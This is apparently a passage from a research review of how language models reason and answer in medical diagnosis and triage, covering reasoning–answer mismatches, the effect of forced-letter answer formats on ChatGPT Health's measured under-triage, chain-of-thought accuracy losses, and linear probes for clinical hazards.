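| Two strongest clues removed | 28 | 20 (71.4%) | 23 | 11 (47.8%) |
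| Most major clues removed | 27 | 17 (63.0%) | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| All versions | 86 | 59 (68.6%) | 100 | 44 (44.0%) |

Ajmal M. and colleagues conclude that most of GPT-4o-mini's errors came from uncertainty in deciding, because the right diagnosis was usually present in its reasoning. The top row of the table adds little support because its 100% is based on two answers, and the full narrative named the disease, so the model could have copied the name into its reasoning.

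The Thinking sections also differ from ordinary thinking text because the prompt specified their steps and GPT-4o-mini had a worked example to imitate. The researchers also tried GPT-5.1 but excluded it because it declined to write out its diagnostic reasoning step by step.

### Treatments named but not chosen

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, found a similar pattern in cancer treatment, using nine newer models released between June 2025 and April 2026. Each model faced 2,005 decisions, 1,586 from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US organisation, and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. The models filled in a form with separate fields for the decision, the next step and the reasoning. A program flagged every item in which the reasoning field contained the correct next step but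 the reply as a whole did not count as correct.

The program flagged between 3.1% and 9.1% of items, depending on the model. The paper's conclusion gives "6% to 9% of failures", which doesn't match its results. Zhang and colleagues call this disagreement between reasoning and conclusion the knowledge-to-action gap, a name that also fits the gap researchers measure with probes.

The reasoning and the conclusion disagreed most often in two situations. When a guideline allowed two or three drug regimens, a model would name the correct one in its reasoning and then ask for more information instead of choosing. When the choice depended on several biomarkers, such as mutations in the tumour's RAS and BRAF genes, a model would identify the decisive biomarker but offer several regimens side by side.

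Some of this hesitation may have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues count 1,337 of the guideline items, about 84%, as requiring the model to ask for more information before acting, including all 920 items with several permitted options. A request for information could have been the right kind of reply even when the program did not accept its details. Two oncologists agreed with 93.1% of the program's verdicts that they could assess, but they checked whether each reply was correct, partly correct or incorrect, not whether its reasoning had settled on the right step.

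A model with a small gap can still perform poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, and also the lowest score on the guideline items. It committed to an action more readily than most models, and often to the wrong one. On 20.9% of the guideline items, it acted when it should have stopped for information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven models that were more cautious.

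### Listing a diagnosis and believing it

Both studies count a correct diagnosis or treatment that appears in the reasoning, even if the model had not settled on it. Doctors routinely write a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They include a condition only because it is worth considering, and they expect most of the entries to be wrong.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain that has spread to his back, and a weaker pulse in his left arm than in his right. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The model's reasoning lists a heart attack, an aortic dissection, a clot in the lung and inflammation around the heart. It cites the normal-looking chest X-ray as evidence against a dissection and ends with "the most likely diagnosis is a heart attack". The answer is also "heart attack".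 Ajmal M. and colleagues' program would count this as a mismatch, although the reasoning and the answer agree.

Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of the case, and the model answers "heart attack" every time. Its reasoning mentions a dissection in seven of them, rejects it in six of those, and ends the seventh with "the working diagnosis is aortic dissection". The loose criterion, which counts any mention of a dissection, gives a mismatch rate of 70%. A stricter criterion, which counts only cases where the reasoning concludes that it is a dissection and the answer names something else, gives 10%. In the other six cases the model weighed the evidence badly, so making its answers follow its reasoning more closely would not help.

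The *CLExEval* experiment made this problem worse by prompting the models to generate three to five possible diagnoses and eliminate the unlikely ones. A model that did this well would often list the correct disease even when it chose another. Medically trained raters scored the quality of GPT-4o-mini's differential reasoning at 0.88 out of 1 and HuatuoGPT's at only 0.55, partly because HuatuoGPT often settled early on a single wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini's higher mismatch rate may therefore partly reflect its better lists.

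The same prompt also asked each model to arrive at a "most likely working diagnosis" before the final response. Comparing that diagnosis with the final one would have been a fairer test. The loose rate doesn't show how often the answer abandoned a conclusion, but it is still useful to a doctor who can read the reasoning, because it shows how often the right diagnosis appears there.

### Reasoning that stops before an answer

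In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter criterion to reasoning that had reached its length limit. They adapted the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B to maternal and child health by training it first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. They tested the model after each stage on 434 cases, arranged in 217 pairs whose differing details usually pointed to different diagnoses.

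Each response had a limit of 3,000 tokens. The model failed to give a usable answer within that limit in 93 cases after the first stage of training and 94 after the second, nearly always because it was still reasoning. In those cases, the researchers' software ended the reasoning if necessary and prompted the model for a diagnosis in a fixed format.

One can look for an answer in the unfinished text before turning to these forced answers. Adewuyi and colleagues wrote rules that search the text for phrases such as "let's go with" or "the most likely diagnosis is", skip any that end in a question mark, and take the last one left. If none is left, the rules return nothing.

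| | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses without a usable answer | 93 | 94 |
| Unfinished text commits to a diagnosis | 75 | 75 |
| Forced answer gives the same diagnosis | 58 (77%) | 67 (89%) |

Most of the forced answers therefore repeated a diagnosis the model had already stated. In one case, the model settled on vasa praevia, a condition in which fetal blood vessels lie across the opening of the womb, and its forced answer was the same. In another, the model chose juvenile arthritis in its reasoning, but its forced answer was osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, which was the correct diagnosis. In a third, the model shortened "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy" to "postpartum hemorrhage", leaving out the clotting disorder that was causing the bleeding, and the automatic evaluator marked the answer wrong.

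Reading the unfinished text also raises the model's measured accuracy. After reinforcement learning, 41 of the 75 extracted diagnoses were correct, but a test that counts missing answers as wrong would have scored all 75 as errors. When it reached the limit, the model had both cases right in 98 of the 217 pairs. Counting the diagnoses stated in its unfinished text raised this to 129, and forcing it to answer raised it to 138.

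The study also found that repeated mentions of a diagnosis late in the reasoning barely distinguished finished responses from unfinished ones. After reinforcement learning, the accepted diagnosis appeared at least twice in the last 500 tokens of reasoning in 338 of the 340 responses that finished normally, and the extracted diagnosis appeared at least twice in 71 of the 75 unfinished ones. Explicit commitments separated the two groups much better, since the model committed itself at least twice in only 15 of the finished responses but in 35 of the unfinished ones. In one unfinished response, it repeatedly wrote "Let's go with gastroschisis", checked for another condition and then chose gastroschisis again.

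The strict rules produce errors too. Of the 17 apparent changes of diagnosis after the first stage of training, at least four came from extracted phrases that weren't diagnoses, including "the cause of the bleeding" and "something like". The comparison also depends on wording, so it would treat "varicella" and "chickenpox" as different diseases. The true rate of change was probably lower than the table shows.

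Human readers can disagree about whether a model's reasoning matches its answer. When two clinicians judged 35 selected cases, one found nine mismatches and the other found one, which was not among the nine. Anyone who reports a mismatch rate based on human judgement should first show that the judges agree on what a mismatch is.

These results suggest that once a model has settled on a diagnosis in its reasoning, its answer usually gives the same one. However, they come from one family of models and from reasoning that was interrupted. Models that finish their reasoning may change their diagnosis at a different rate.

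### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A disagreement is harder to notice when the conclusion is right and the reasoning is wrong. Suppose a model correctly advises a doctor to stop a patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, but gives an allergy as the reason. According to the notes, the patient's sister has the allergy. The patient needs to stop the drug because his kidneys are failing. A test that scored only the advice would mark it correct, but a doctor who believed the explanation might not check whether the patient's other drugs were safe for his kidneys.

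As *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) points out, researchers will usually miss such cases unless they evaluate the explanations of correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (2025) describes two things to look for in responses with a correct final answer. One is a faulty step that the model later corrects without acknowledging the error, and the other is an illogical shortcut that it presents as a justification. The rate that matters is then

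flawed-reasoning rate = correct answers with flawed reasoning ÷ all correct answers

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, checked the reasoning of GPT-4, a model from 2023, against real patients' notes. They asked the model to reason step by step and then answer. The tasks ranged from finding a fact in the notes to recommending treatment. Annotators examined 600 responses about breast and pancreatic cancer, which the researchers used to develop a classification of errors. The annotators then examined 822 responses about prostate cancer.

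GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its responses, and 85.4% of the errors were failures of reasoning rather than comprehension. The 23.1% includes responses with both right and wrong final answers, so it isn't the flawed-reasoning rate.

Kenaston and colleagues define premature closure as reaching an appropriate answer without sufficient evidence. It accounted for fewer than 10% of the errors in the responses for the breast and pancreatic cancer notes. Since 27.4% of those responses contained an error, this suggests that fewer than about 3% had this fault. Other kinds of error could also accompany a correct answer, so the total share of responses with flawed reasoning and a correct answer may be higher.

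Much of the study's evidence concerns flawed reasoning that accompanied bad advice. Recommendations with reasoning errors were more likely to depart from the guidelines, and clinicians who didn't know the annotators' classifications gave them lower scores for clinical impact. Confirmation bias, anchoring on one piece of information and stark omissions were especially common among the potentially harmful recommendations. These results are a good reason to check the reasoning, but they are distinct from cases in which faulty reasoning led to a correct answer.

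Labels such as "confirmation bias" also need care, because they describe mistakes in human thought. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which applied similar labels to DeepSeek-R1, acknowledges that this is speculative and relies on analysis of the written text. *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification* (2025) likewise warns that the reasoning it examined for errors may be a post-hoc rationalisation. An annotator can establish that a paragraph doesn't use a test result, but can't tell from the paragraph alone whether the model used it.

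### When diagnosis and reasoning score alike

A large study of hospital patients seems to contradict these findings. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten commercial models the records of patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans and laboratory results. Pairs of specialists agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 cases. A jury of three language models then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on several measures, including diagnostic accuracy and the quality of the clinical reasoning.

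Over 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three or more points. Ten models and 300 cases make at most 3,000 combinations, so the 3,033 must include something else. Bassett and colleagues conclude that diagnosis and reasoning are tightly connected and that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

In the results, an excellent diagnosis seldom came with terrible reasoning, or the reverse. But on a scale from 1 to 5, a reply could still score 5 for its diagnosis and only 3 for its reasoning. The final scores were also averages over three jurors, which would reduce the effect of one juror's extreme score.

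The jury's procedure could have raised the correlation. The same jurors scored both qualities, and they could see the reference diagnosis. A juror who knows that the diagnosis is wrong may well mark down the argument for it, however careful it is. The jurors didn't see the patients' records, so they couldn't reliably tell whether a model had invented a blood result or misread a note. In the metformin example, they couldn't have known that the allergy belonged to the patient's sister. Kenaston and colleagues' annotators had the notes and could catch such mistakes.

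Ajmal M. and colleagues found that language models can be poor judges of reasoning. They gave four models the case, the correct diagnosis and responses that human raters had scored as failures. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the failures in diagnosis but 97.0% of those in differential reasoning. Bassett and colleagues used much stronger models as jurors, which were about one point stricter than the specialists on average, but the jury's reasoning scores still had a correlation of only 0.66 with the specialists' scores. The correlation for a second panel of doctors was lower (0.31), so human scores would not have reliably shown how good the reasoning was either.

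The reasoning that the jury scored was also part of the visible answer. Each model had to justify its diagnosis, so it could write reasons to fit it. If the model's deliberation had pointed to a different disease, the jury would not have known. The mismatches that Ajmal M. and colleagues looked for could therefore occur in the same replies that received matching scores.

Better jurors with access to every record would still measure quality rather than faithfulness. The model that took its gout diagnosis from the referral letter but cited the crystals as its reason would score 5 for both diagnosis and reasoning. Whenever a letter was wrong, the model would argue for the wrong diagnosis and score low on both. Over many patients, the two scores would correlate almost perfectly, although the explanations never mentioned the letter. A model that matched patterns and composed its reasons afterwards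 could therefore produce the result that Bassett and colleagues take as evidence against pattern-matching.

A faithful explanation can also score badly. If the model wrote "I chose gout because the referral letter suggested it", a specialist would call that poor clinical reasoning, even if the patient did have gout. The scores for the reasoning and the diagnosis would then disagree, but the doctor would know what the diagnosis was based on and could check the joint fluid herself.

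## How the requested format changes a medical answer

Many tests of medical models prescribe the form of the answer. In the forced-letter format, the model must reply with one option letter, such as A, B, C or D, even when no option fits, so the letter reflects this instruction as well as the model's advice. Suppose a model would have told a patient to see a doctor this afternoon, but the nearest options are "within 24–48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now". Either letter misstates the advice, and a researcher who sees only the letter can't tell that the model would have said something else.

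### ChatGPT Health and four emergency vignettes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers the public's health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They submitted each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone such as a friend had offered an opinion, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as limited insurance. This gave 960 responses.

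Every prompt required an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter from A to D and a confidence rating, in that order. The letter A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. Every prompt also required the system to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians set the correct answers. For half the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring letters. For example, either C or D was correct for a calf that had swollen after a long flight. D was the only correct answer for just four vignettes. These four described an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without test findings. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

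ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of the 64 responses to these four vignettes. This is the source of the headline finding that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection) and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Across all six illnesses, the rate would be 33 in 192, or 17%, so it depends heavily on which emergencies a test includes.

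A reviewer made a similar point in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), noting that the system seemed to do better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also observed that the 16 conditions had little effect on the answers overall, so the 960 responses did not amount to 960 separate tests. The 64 emergency responses covered only two illnesses, so they provide much less evidence about the system than responses to 64 different patients would.

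### Dangers named and then discounted

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, states that the system often identified dangerous findings in its explanations but still reassured the patient. The published explanations support this. In one asthma reply, the system called the patient's raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then discounted the danger because the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and the patient could still speak in full sentences.

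The supplement to the paper quotes all five replies that under-triaged ketoacidosis. In each, the system named the condition or warned that the patient could get worse, but also cited something reassuring, such as normal potassium or the patient's ability to sip water. All five came from the version with laboratory results. When the system saw only the symptoms, it chose D in all 16 responses. The laboratory results confirmed the emergency, but they also included normal values that the system could cite as reasons to wait.

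In these replies, the explanation argued for less urgent care and the letter followed from it, unlike cases in which a model names the right diagnosis in its reasoning but gives another in its answer. The mistake was one of judgement, and a doctor could have found it by reading the explanation. A patient would more likely have believed the reassurance. The study examined only the visible answer, so it does not show whether the system had assessed the danger differently in its thinking text.

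One asthma reply comes closer to contradicting itself. Its explanation describes the patient's condition as "unstable" and in need of "prompt treatment", but its letter answer means the patient can wait up to two days. The system may have meant that the patient should see a doctor that day, which was not one of the four lettered options.

A newer study suggests that other chatbots can also recognise danger without giving the right advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions and includes 50 high-risk replies from each model. ChatGPT-5.5 identified every warning sign in 44 replies and gave acceptable triage advice in 42. The figures were 39 and 36 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 34 and 31 for Grok 4.1. At least two replies from ChatGPT-5.5 and three from each of the other models must therefore have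 identified every warning sign without giving acceptable advice. Under-triage rates ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

### An asthma case with and without a letter

Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt could not capture the hedged advice a model might give in an open conversation. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that OpenAI raised a related objection, telling NBC News that it had designed the system for a back-and-forth exchange rather than a single reply to a fixed scenario.

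Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format affected models' triage. An earlier title made the stronger claim that triage failure was due to "evaluation format, not model capability". In the October 2026 version, they report two studies with conflicting results and withdraw the general claim that letting models respond naturally corrects their triage failures.

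The first study used 17 new scenarios, which the researchers generated with language models under a physician's direction. Five models averaged 63.6% correct under restrictions like those in the original test and 70.1% when they could reply naturally to a patient's message. The largest differences came from an asthma case that each model answered 25 times in each format:

| Model | Recommended emergency care, forced letter | Recommended emergency care, free text |
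|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A smaller experiment on this case and a ketoacidosis case helps identify which instruction mattered. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 5 of 10 runs when it had to choose a lettered answer. The figure stayed at 5 when the researchers added, one at a time, a word limit, a ban on clarifying questions, and an instruction to use only the information in the message. It rose to 10 when they removed the requirement to choose a letter.

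However, the effect of the forced letter depended on the patient's message. When the asthma patient sent a shorter message without measurements, each of the five models chose emergency care in 5 of 5 runs, even with a forced letter. With a fuller message in a patient's words, Claude Opus 4.6 never chose it, though it always had with the structured version. This one case shows that a forced letter can produce an apparent failure, but not how often that happens.

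### The fuller replication

The second study tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the original 60 vignettes. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a message from a patient, keeping all the facts, and a clinician checked the rewrites. They tested both the original wording and the patient's wording, each with and without a letter answer. Two language models assigned a letter to each free-text reply.

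| | Answer includes a letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% correct | 80.6% correct |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% correct | 78.7% correct |

This time free text did slightly worse than the original prompt, and the patient's wording with a forced letter did best. Removing the answer instructions from the original wording made no significant difference. With the patient's wording, the forced letter scored 5.7 points higher than free text, a statistically significant difference.

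Claude Opus scored 9.2 points lower, and GPT-5.3 Instant 7.5 points lower, with the patient's wording and a free-text reply than with the original prompt. The scores of GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models changed by less than one point. Developers therefore can't assume that if a format improves one model's triage, it will improve another's.

The next table covers the four emergency vignettes. The ChatGPT Health column comes from the original test, and the other columns combine results from the six models. Where the two judges disagreed about the free-text replies, the table gives both counts.

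| Replies that chose emergency care | ChatGPT Health, 16 conditions | Original prompt | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
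| Overall under-triage | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The replication used only the version of each vignette in which the patient was a white man who faced no obstacle to care and whom nobody had reassured or alarmed. ChatGPT Health chose D on three of those four prompts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that this is the appropriate figure to compare with the six models' results on the original prompt, rather than the 51.6% that makes them seem far safer than ChatGPT Health.

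The conditions they left out can greatly affect a model's recommendation. Their first study also tested the two symptoms-only emergencies under all 16 conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis in 8 of 8 runs when the message didn't include someone else's opinion of the symptoms, but in only 1 of 8 when it did. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16 runs. In the original test, such opinions had no significant effect on cases with a single right answer, but they changed the recommendation more often in cases with two acceptable answers (13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3%). A low under-triage rate on the plain vignettes therefore doesn't show what a model would tell the woman with the swollen calf, whose friend thinks she has pulled a muscle.

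### Turning a plan into a letter

The free-text replies under-triaged the emergency vignettes 50% of the time, but the judges never classified a reply lower than C. Many of these replies gave a plan whose urgency depended on something the patient had not yet checked.

The symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette shows how a judge turns such a plan into an error. The patient is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty, is urinating a lot and feels slightly sick. In free text, the models said this looked like ketoacidosis and told him to check his glucose and ketones now and see a doctor today. They told him to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them.

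The researchers told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. The main recommendation in this reply is to see a doctor today. The scale has no letter for that, so a judge has to choose between C, which allows 24–48 hours, and D, which means now. If the judge picks C, the reply counts as under-triage because the correct answer is D.

If this patient followed the plan and tested himself, he would get the readings given in the other version of the vignette. His glucose would be 320 milligrams per decilitre and his blood ketones 2.8 millimoles per litre, both well above normal. Under the plan, he would then go to the emergency department, as he would if he had no way to test himself. He would wait for an appointment later that day only if his readings were not high.

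A patient given the plan might still misread the result or stop reading at "see a doctor today". Ramaswamy and colleagues note that people in controlled studies misapplied a system's advice even when it was correct. A forced D, which plainly tells the patient to go now, avoids that risk but would also send patients with normal readings to the emergency department.

Using a keyword search, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the 720 free-text replies made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. They regard these replies as the first turn of a conversation that the test never continued. They think the most important missing experiment is to have the patient answer from a prepared script before anyone scores the advice. That experiment would also test OpenAI's objection. Until someone runs it, the objection is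 a reason to doubt the 52% figure but not evidence that the system would have done better.

### A changed recommendation or a changed score

The ketoacidosis example suggests that scoring creates part of the gap between free text and letters, but the experiment can't show how much, because the researchers obtained a separate response in each format instead of scoring one response in two ways. When a model wrote "see a doctor today" in free text and chose D in the letter format, its judgement may have been the same both times. The instruction to answer with a letter may also have changed its advice, because a model that can't recommend same-day care has to decide whether two days is too long to wait. The letter-only replies contained no explanation, so they don't show which of these happened.

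The scoring also differed between formats, since two language models had to interpret the prose answers, whereas a letter needs no interpretation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conclude only that measured accuracy depends on the format. Elsewhere, they call the advice in the two formats "identical", which is a stronger claim than their design supports.

The disagreements between the judges are better evidence about scoring because both judges read the same text. When the researchers removed the answer instructions from the original symptoms-only ketoacidosis prompt, each of the six models gave one reply. One judge classified one of the six replies as emergency advice, and the other classified five. The under-triage rate was therefore 83% under the first judge and 17% under the second. This was an extreme case, since the judges disagreed on only 11.5% of replies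 overall.

The emergency vignettes also explain only part of the difference. With the patient's wording, the forced letter produced about 41 more correct results out of 720 than free text did. The four emergency vignettes supplied about 14 of those 41, a large share for 48 replies. A better experiment would have the model choose a letter after writing its free-text reply, and have clinicians classify the same reply on a scale that includes same-day care. If the model chose D and the clinicians chose "today", the difference would come from the options.

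The correct answers are open to dispute. A clinician who reviewed a small sample of the free-text advice judged 20 of 23 replies safe and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. She co-wrote the paper, and her view must be weighed against that of three physicians who relied on published guidelines. The disagreement is easier to understand for the symptoms-only version, in which the patient can speak in full sentences after using his inhaler four times. The other version includes low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which the original researchers treat as signs of approaching respiratory failure.

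A companion study found that the same format can also help one small model and hurt another. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to three open-weight models. With the patient's wording, free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's from 81.7% to 71.7%. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points, though that difference could be due to chance.

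When the smaller Gemma model had to answer with a single letter, it often chose B where C was correct. The researchers then tried the recommendations in all 23 other possible orders, and the model's average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. The model had no general preference for the letter B, so its errors seem to have come from how its preferred recommendations interacted with the original order of the options.

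The companion study also let the judges mark a reply as "deferred" if it depended on missing information. Both judges did so for only four replies from the larger Gemma model, two from Qwen and none from the smaller Gemma model, and these accounted for little or none of the gap. Conditional plans therefore can't explain the format's effect in every model. The researchers also found that information about urgency was equally easy to read from the models' activations in both formats while the models processed the case.

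### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

A prompt can also prescribe what comes before the answer. In medicine, chain-of-thought prompting may improve accuracy less often than people expect.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included classifying diseases, extracting information and answering questions. They used two prompts, one asking for only the final answer and the other asking for step-by-step reasoning as well. Asking for reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 models (86%). GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, while weaker models tended to lose more. The other 13 models gained at most 2.2 points.

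The losses in accuracy grew with the length of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues sorted each model's responses by length and compared the two prompts on the same items, so harder questions alone don't explain the pattern. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5 points with its shortest reasoning to 15 with its longest. Models lost less when their reasoning repeated more of the medical concepts in the original text. Restating a long note in its own words gives a model more chances to drop or add a detail, which would fit both patterns, but the researchers did not test whether shortening the reasoning restored accuracy.

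The type of task probably matters too. Finding a drug's name in a note requires careful reading more than a chain of inference. Some of the loss may come from the required format, because a model that writes at length may not give its final answer in a form the scoring program accepts. DeepSeek-R1 can write thinking text under either prompt, so its result measures the effect of requesting more written reasoning, not the effect of reasoning compared with none.

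A more specific request gave better results in triage. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues added an instruction to the patient-style messages to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider how serious a condition was separately from how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3%, the highest scores in the paper. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7% with extended thinking off and 81.7% with it on. The researchers ran each case only once, so the difference between Claude's two scores is three cases out of 60. They hypothesize that combining a long instruction with extended thinking may lead a model to give unnecessarily urgent advice.

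### Reasoning only when the question needs it

If written steps help with only some questions, a model could decide when to write them. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on four sets of medical questions. They prompted each model to first judge whether a question needed reasoning. If the model judged that it did, it wrote out its steps before answering. Otherwise, it answered directly.

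This method took 13% to 45% less time than always reasoning. Accuracy fell in six of the eight combinations of model and question set, but by no more than 2.9 percentage points. The largest change in accuracy was an increase from 66.0% to 71.7%, for Qwen on a set of only 244 questions from Spanish healthcare exams. In a separate comparison, Qwen's accuracy tended to peak when its reasoning was about 200 to 300 words long and to decline beyond that, which is consistent with the losses Wu and colleagues found.

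The savings show that much of the written reasoning had little effect on accuracy. But the main comparison had no condition in which the models never reasoned, so it doesn't show whether they correctly identified the questions that needed reasoning. With selective reasoning, a doctor also gets no written steps for questions the model treats as simple, so if the model has misjudged a question, she can't check its reasoning for the mistake.

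### Reasoning styles on request

An older study, *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, shows how readily a model can adapt the style of its explanation to a request. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to diagnose patients described in exam questions, without answer options. They used one prompt for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and four for styles that doctors learn: listing possible diagnoses, matching symptoms to diseases, working from the biology, and updating probabilities as evidence arrives.

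Reasoning in steps raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy from 31% to 46%, so the losses Wu and colleagues found do not apply to every medical task. GPT-4 scored 76% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and between 72% and 78% with the four clinical styles, and none of the differences was statistically significant. It could write like a doctor estimating probabilities or like one tracing a disease mechanism, with little change in its overall accuracy.

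Savage and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have reached its diagnosis first and then explained it in whatever style the prompt requested. They also considered that it might reason differently from people, or that the questions contained too little information for any style to improve the result. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities. If a doctor asks for probabilities and gets them, that is evidence that the model followed her instruction, not that it used probabilities to reach the diagnosis.

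The explanations were still useful for finding errors. In a sample of 100, Savage and colleagues found false logic in 65% of the explanations for wrong answers and 18% of those for correct ones. If 76% of all answers were correct, an answer with no such flaw in its explanation would be correct about 88% of the time, and one with a flaw about 47%. A doctor could use this to decide which answers to check first, whether or not the explanation described how GPT-4 reached them.

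## What the model's activations show about a clinical case

When a model's output advises a patient with an emergency to wait, the written answer may not show whether the model failed to detect the emergency or detected it and still produced the wrong advice. Several research groups have examined activations to tell which happened. They can read much clinical information there, but they have had much less success showing that the model uses it.

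### Linear probes

A linear probe takes activations as input and gives a probability as output. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, each layer produces 3,584 numbers for every token. To build a probe for emergencies, a researcher runs the model on several hundred patient messages that doctors have already labelled. She records the numbers from one layer and averages them over each message. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for emergencies and low for other messages:

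probability of an emergency = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher tests the probe on messages she held back from its training. The language model itself doesn't change.

The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen emergency higher than a randomly chosen routine message. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every emergency above every routine message gives 1.

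A high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. The probe learned from the doctors' labels, which the model never saw. If the woman with the swollen calf says she is short of breath, the activations will contain some trace of those words. A probe can learn that such words often mean an emergency, whether or not they affect the model's advice.

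To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. In the simplest method, called steering, they add a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model is running:

new activations = h + α × v

The direction v might point from routine cases towards emergencies, and α sets how far the activations move along it. A fair test also moves the activations the same distance in a random direction, because any disturbance can change some answers.

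### A probe for clinical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried both to read the signal and to change it. They used 400 patient messages and case notes. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency, and that 256 were benign. Qwen 2.5 7B assessed each case in free text, and a program searched its replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen caught 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A probe on one of its later layers reached an AUROC of 0.982.

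The study's main result is a 53-point "knowledge-action gap", calculated by subtracting the model's 45.1% sensitivity from the probe's 98.2% AUROC. However, AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. If a researcher set the probe's cut-off so high that it flagged only half of the hazards, its AUROC would still be 0.982, and the same subtraction would give a 48-point gap even though both numbers came from the same probe.

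Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly, while Qwen's replies were correct in 281 of 400 (70.3%), a gap of 26 percentage points.

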